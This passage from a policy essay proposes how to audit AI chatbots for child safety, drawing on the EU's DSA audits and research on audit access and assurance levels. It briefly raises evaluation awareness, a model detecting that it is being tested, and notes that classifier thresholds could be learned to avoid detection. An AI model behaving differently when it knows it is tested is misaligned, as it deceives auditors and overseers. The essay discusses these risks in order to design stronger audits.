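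The first DSA audit reports are long but often shallow. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found little sign that auditors had tried out the platforms in depth. EY and Meta agreed that EY would not interpret the law, and EY judged Facebook partly by Meta's own definitions. For example, Meta had defined "timely" handling of a complaint as within 72 hours. In its YouTube report, EY expressed no opinion on the design or operation of the algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in other reports. A chatbot audit with the same exclusion would not assess the model that generates replies to children.

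Auditors also applied different standards. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors checked eight platforms' compliance with a rule on labelling influencers' advertising. The auditors found all eight compliant, although they interpreted the rule differently and some checked much more carefully than others. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) examined reports on 19 services and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices.

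FTI Consulting criticised how X assessed risks and was the only auditor in the first round to give a negative opinion on those duties. X declined to follow its recommendations and hired a different firm, BDO, for the next audit. Albert recounts that BDO followed an industry guideline and gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. X was entitled to change auditors, and companies do so for ordinary reasons, but other auditors will have noticed that X replaced FTI after a negative opinion.

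Child safety audits could have the same problem. OpenAI faces dozens of lawsuits over suicide and self-harm, and a cautious auditor might decline to give an opinion on that subject until the courts had ruled. California could prevent this by requiring auditors to reach a conclusion on every part of the audit and to explain any evidence they could not obtain.

The DSA has stronger publication rules. Companies must publish the audit reports, apart from sensitive passages, which is why Holznagel, Albert and Zornetta could criticise the auditors' work. Companies published a third round in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) introduces a public library that lets readers search the documents with an AI assistant. In California, the public will see only the operator's summary, so a weak audit could go unnoticed.

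### ChatGPT comes under the European rules

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being.

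These duties clearly apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is less clear whether they apply when ChatGPT talks with a teenager about suicide without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that ordinary chat could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must also assess. The Commission has not settled the question.

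If the broader reading prevails, Europeans may see an audit of ChatGPT's effects on minors before Californians do. Platforms the Commission designated in 2023 published their first audits in late 2024, so ChatGPT's could appear in late 2027 or 2028. Vetted researchers will also be able to request internal data from OpenAI to study these risks. California legislators removed a similar provision from their bill.

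### What different kinds of access reveal

Most DSA auditors relied heavily on documents, while most outside researchers can only send messages to a product. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that sending messages is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor who can also examine a model's inner workings can find faults that ordinary questions miss and explain them better. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see records of how the company built and tested the model.

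For chatbots and vulnerable users, each kind of access answers a different question.

| Access | What an auditor can learn | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | Whether the company ran tests and acted on failures | Whether it chose easy questions or left out bad results |
| The finished app | How the chatbot answers the auditor's questions | How often real users ask such questions |
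| Logs and conversations | How many crises the system missed, and whether alerts went out | What happened to the user afterwards |
| System prompts, classifier settings and the model itself | Why a safeguard failed, and whether the model recognised a test | How much harm the failure caused |

An auditor could use logs to settle the dispute between the Youth AI Safety Institute and OpenAI over parental alerts. They could check when each pair of accounts was linked, whether the classifier flagged the conversation and whether a message left OpenAI's servers.

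Access to the model's internal calculations matters less for most of these questions. A parent needs to know that the chatbot gave a dangerous answer, and an auditor can establish that without such access. The main exception is evaluation awareness, meaning a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, because the model's answers alone will not reveal it.

### Levels of assurance

Readers of an audit also need to know how far to trust it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of the most capable AI systems, and includes the facilitation of self-harm among the risks to audit. The corresponding author works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent AI audits.

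| Level | What it offers | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Conclusions mainly about one system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best of current practice, proposed as a baseline |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of the whole organisation | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, and a fuller range of systems and risks | Not yet feasible |
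| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

California's child safety audit does not fully match any of the levels. It covers the organisation's policies and staff, as a level 2 audit would, but the auditor could rely almost entirely on the operator's documents. If the report and both summaries had to state how much the auditor had verified independently, readers would be less likely to mistake a document review for a test of the chatbot.

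Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when the facts behind them change, so an audit of one model would not count as evidence about its replacement. This is a sensible rule for chatbots because it would stop an operator from advertising a two-year-old audit of a model it had retired.

Several of the contributors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems and could gain business if governments adopted the proposal. This is a reason to ask for evidence that a more expensive audit finds more faults, though it does not make the levels less useful.

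### Security and privacy objections

Companies have good reasons to limit access. A stolen model could run without safeguards, and someone who knew a classifier's thresholds could learn to avoid detection.

Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms. A company could let a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on its premises under a confidentiality agreement. An AI could also summarise records that are too sensitive to share. In a chatbot audit, that summary could miss serious failures, as the AI graders in the VERA-MH study did, so a clinician should read a random sample of the original conversations.

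Privacy is a harder problem, because users who told a chatbot about an overdose or an eating disorder did not expect an auditor to read it. The auditor could run its analysis program on the company's computers and receive only totals, such as the number of crises that led to no referral. People would still have to read a sample of conversations, but the company could first remove identifying details and give access only to clinicians with a duty of confidentiality. Some users would still object, and the company should tell users in advance that their conversations may be audited.

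### Protection for outside testers

Outside testers may need legal protection, even though they don't need access to company secrets. A persona test involves giving a false age, and large tests often require automation. Either can break a company's terms of service, and the company could respond by closing the testers' accounts or suing them.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) called for a "safe harbour", a commitment not to penalise people who test a system in good faith and follow set rules. It also called for companies to accept standardised reports of all kinds of flaws and to pass them on to other companies whose products may share the fault. OpenAI left most of CCDH's reports unanswered, which shows why a right to test is of limited use without someone to receive the results.

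The rules should protect the public as well as the tester. Brundage and colleagues support safe harbours only for testers who follow established good practice, and warn against leaving a gap in liability. For tests on self-harm, substance use and eating disorders, it would be reasonable to require testers to use invented people, report severe failures promptly and never publish usable instructions. The company should not be able to withdraw protection because the findings embarrass it. A company can waive its own right to sue, but protection from prosecutors or third parties would require legislation.

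### A combined design

These findings suggest auditing the organisation infrequently and the product more often. California's two-year cycle is adequate for the organisational audit. Its auditor would review the operator's risk assessment, staffing and crisis protocol, and have clinicians read samples of both the conversations the classifier had flagged and those it had not.

A separate laboratory would test the finished app four times a year without warning. In Gujarat, auditors scheduled their visits in advance, which gave plants a chance to run cleaner on the day. An app's operator could also tighten its filters if it knew the test week. The laboratory would therefore use ordinary-looking accounts, some several weeks old and some linked to a parent's account, and the operator would not know which accounts were the laboratory's.

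| | Process audit | Product test | Retest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When | Every two years | Four times a year, unannounced | After each major update |
| What the auditor examines | Documents, staff, logs and conversations | The finished app | The finished app |
| Questions | None of its own | Half fixed, half fresh | Fixed |
| Who selects the auditor | Operator, from the state register | State agency, at random | Same laboratory as the last product test |
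| Who pays | Operator | Central fund | Central fund |

The laboratory would use 100 fixed and 100 fresh prompts in each of the three categories, with two conversations per prompt. It would keep the fixed prompts secret and use them to see whether the product is changing, and use the fresh ones to check whether the operator has merely learned to pass the test.

Suppose the chatbot fails in 4% of conversations about eating disorders on the fixed prompts and in 12% on the fresh ones. With a correlation of 0.5 between repeats, the margin of error on that 8-point gap is about 6.4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The fresh prompts may be harder, so the laboratory should also test both sets on a chatbot whose operator could not have seen either.

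The process auditor would compare these results with the operator's own. If the operator had reported a 2% failure rate and the laboratory found 12%, the auditor would have to find out why. The operator might have used easier questions, tested the model without the app's memory, or defined harm more narrowly. Auditors working only from documents, as many did under the DSA, would have no second figure to compare with the operator's.

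A new model or any change to the crisis classifier, the safety instructions or the use of memory should trigger a retest. The operator would have to notify the state of each change, but it might overlook one or call it minor. A short weekly check of 60 fixed prompts, with eight or more failures as the alarm threshold, would provide some protection. If a chatbot normally fails 5% of the prompts, it would reach that threshold by chance in only about 1% of weeks. If its failure rate rose to 20%, it would reach the threshold more than 90% of the time. The check would miss smaller changes, so the full tests are still necessary.

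The laboratory would report severe failures to the operator at once. It would publish the counts for each category after giving the operator a short period to correct factual errors, but would keep the prompts and transcripts private. A second laboratory would check its work by repeating a random 20% of the tests within days, before the product changed.

### Costs and people

Child safety audits have no market price yet. The trade groups cited the cost of European audits, which cover many more duties. The cost of the product tests is easier to estimate. The hourly rates and times below are assumptions.

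| Item, for one product test | Work | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Holding 1,200 conversations in the app | 200 hours at $50 | $10,000 |
| AI grading of every conversation | $1 each | $1,200 |
| Two clinicians each reading the same 300 conversations | 100 hours at $200 | $20,000 |
| Clinicians writing 300 fresh prompts | 75 hours at $200 | $15,000 |
| Total | | $46,200 |

Four tests would cost about $185,000 a year. At OpenAI's recent pace of about eight major updates a year, retests with the fixed prompts would add roughly $125,000. The total of $310,000 is about 0.06% of annual revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold. Back-checks, management and legal advice would raise the bill, but a company of that size could afford even several times that amount.

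Staffing these audits may be harder than funding them. Accounting firms know how to examine controls but not how to judge a chatbot's reply to a girl hiding an eating disorder, and most clinicians have never examined a classifier's logs. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations form consortia or subcontract the skills they lack, which would suit these audits well. The team would need separate specialists in suicide risk among young people, eating disorders and addiction, since a specialist in one may miss danger in another.

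The tests would require a manageable amount of clinicians' time. If 20 operators each had four product tests a year and the laboratories shared the fresh prompts, clinicians would spend about 8,300 hours a year on the tests, the equivalent of five full-time jobs. Retests and process audits would add to this. Conflicts of interest could reduce the number of eligible clinicians, because companies such as OpenAI already consult many such specialists. Barring anyone who had ever advised an operator might exclude many of the best candidates, so a waiting period and public disclosure of past work would be more practical.

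Product tests could also cover the companies that California exempts from audits until 2032. A laboratory needs only an account to test an app, so a small operator would not have to hire an auditor or prepare documents. The state could start with the exempt apps that have the most teenage users and order a fuller investigation only where the results were bad.
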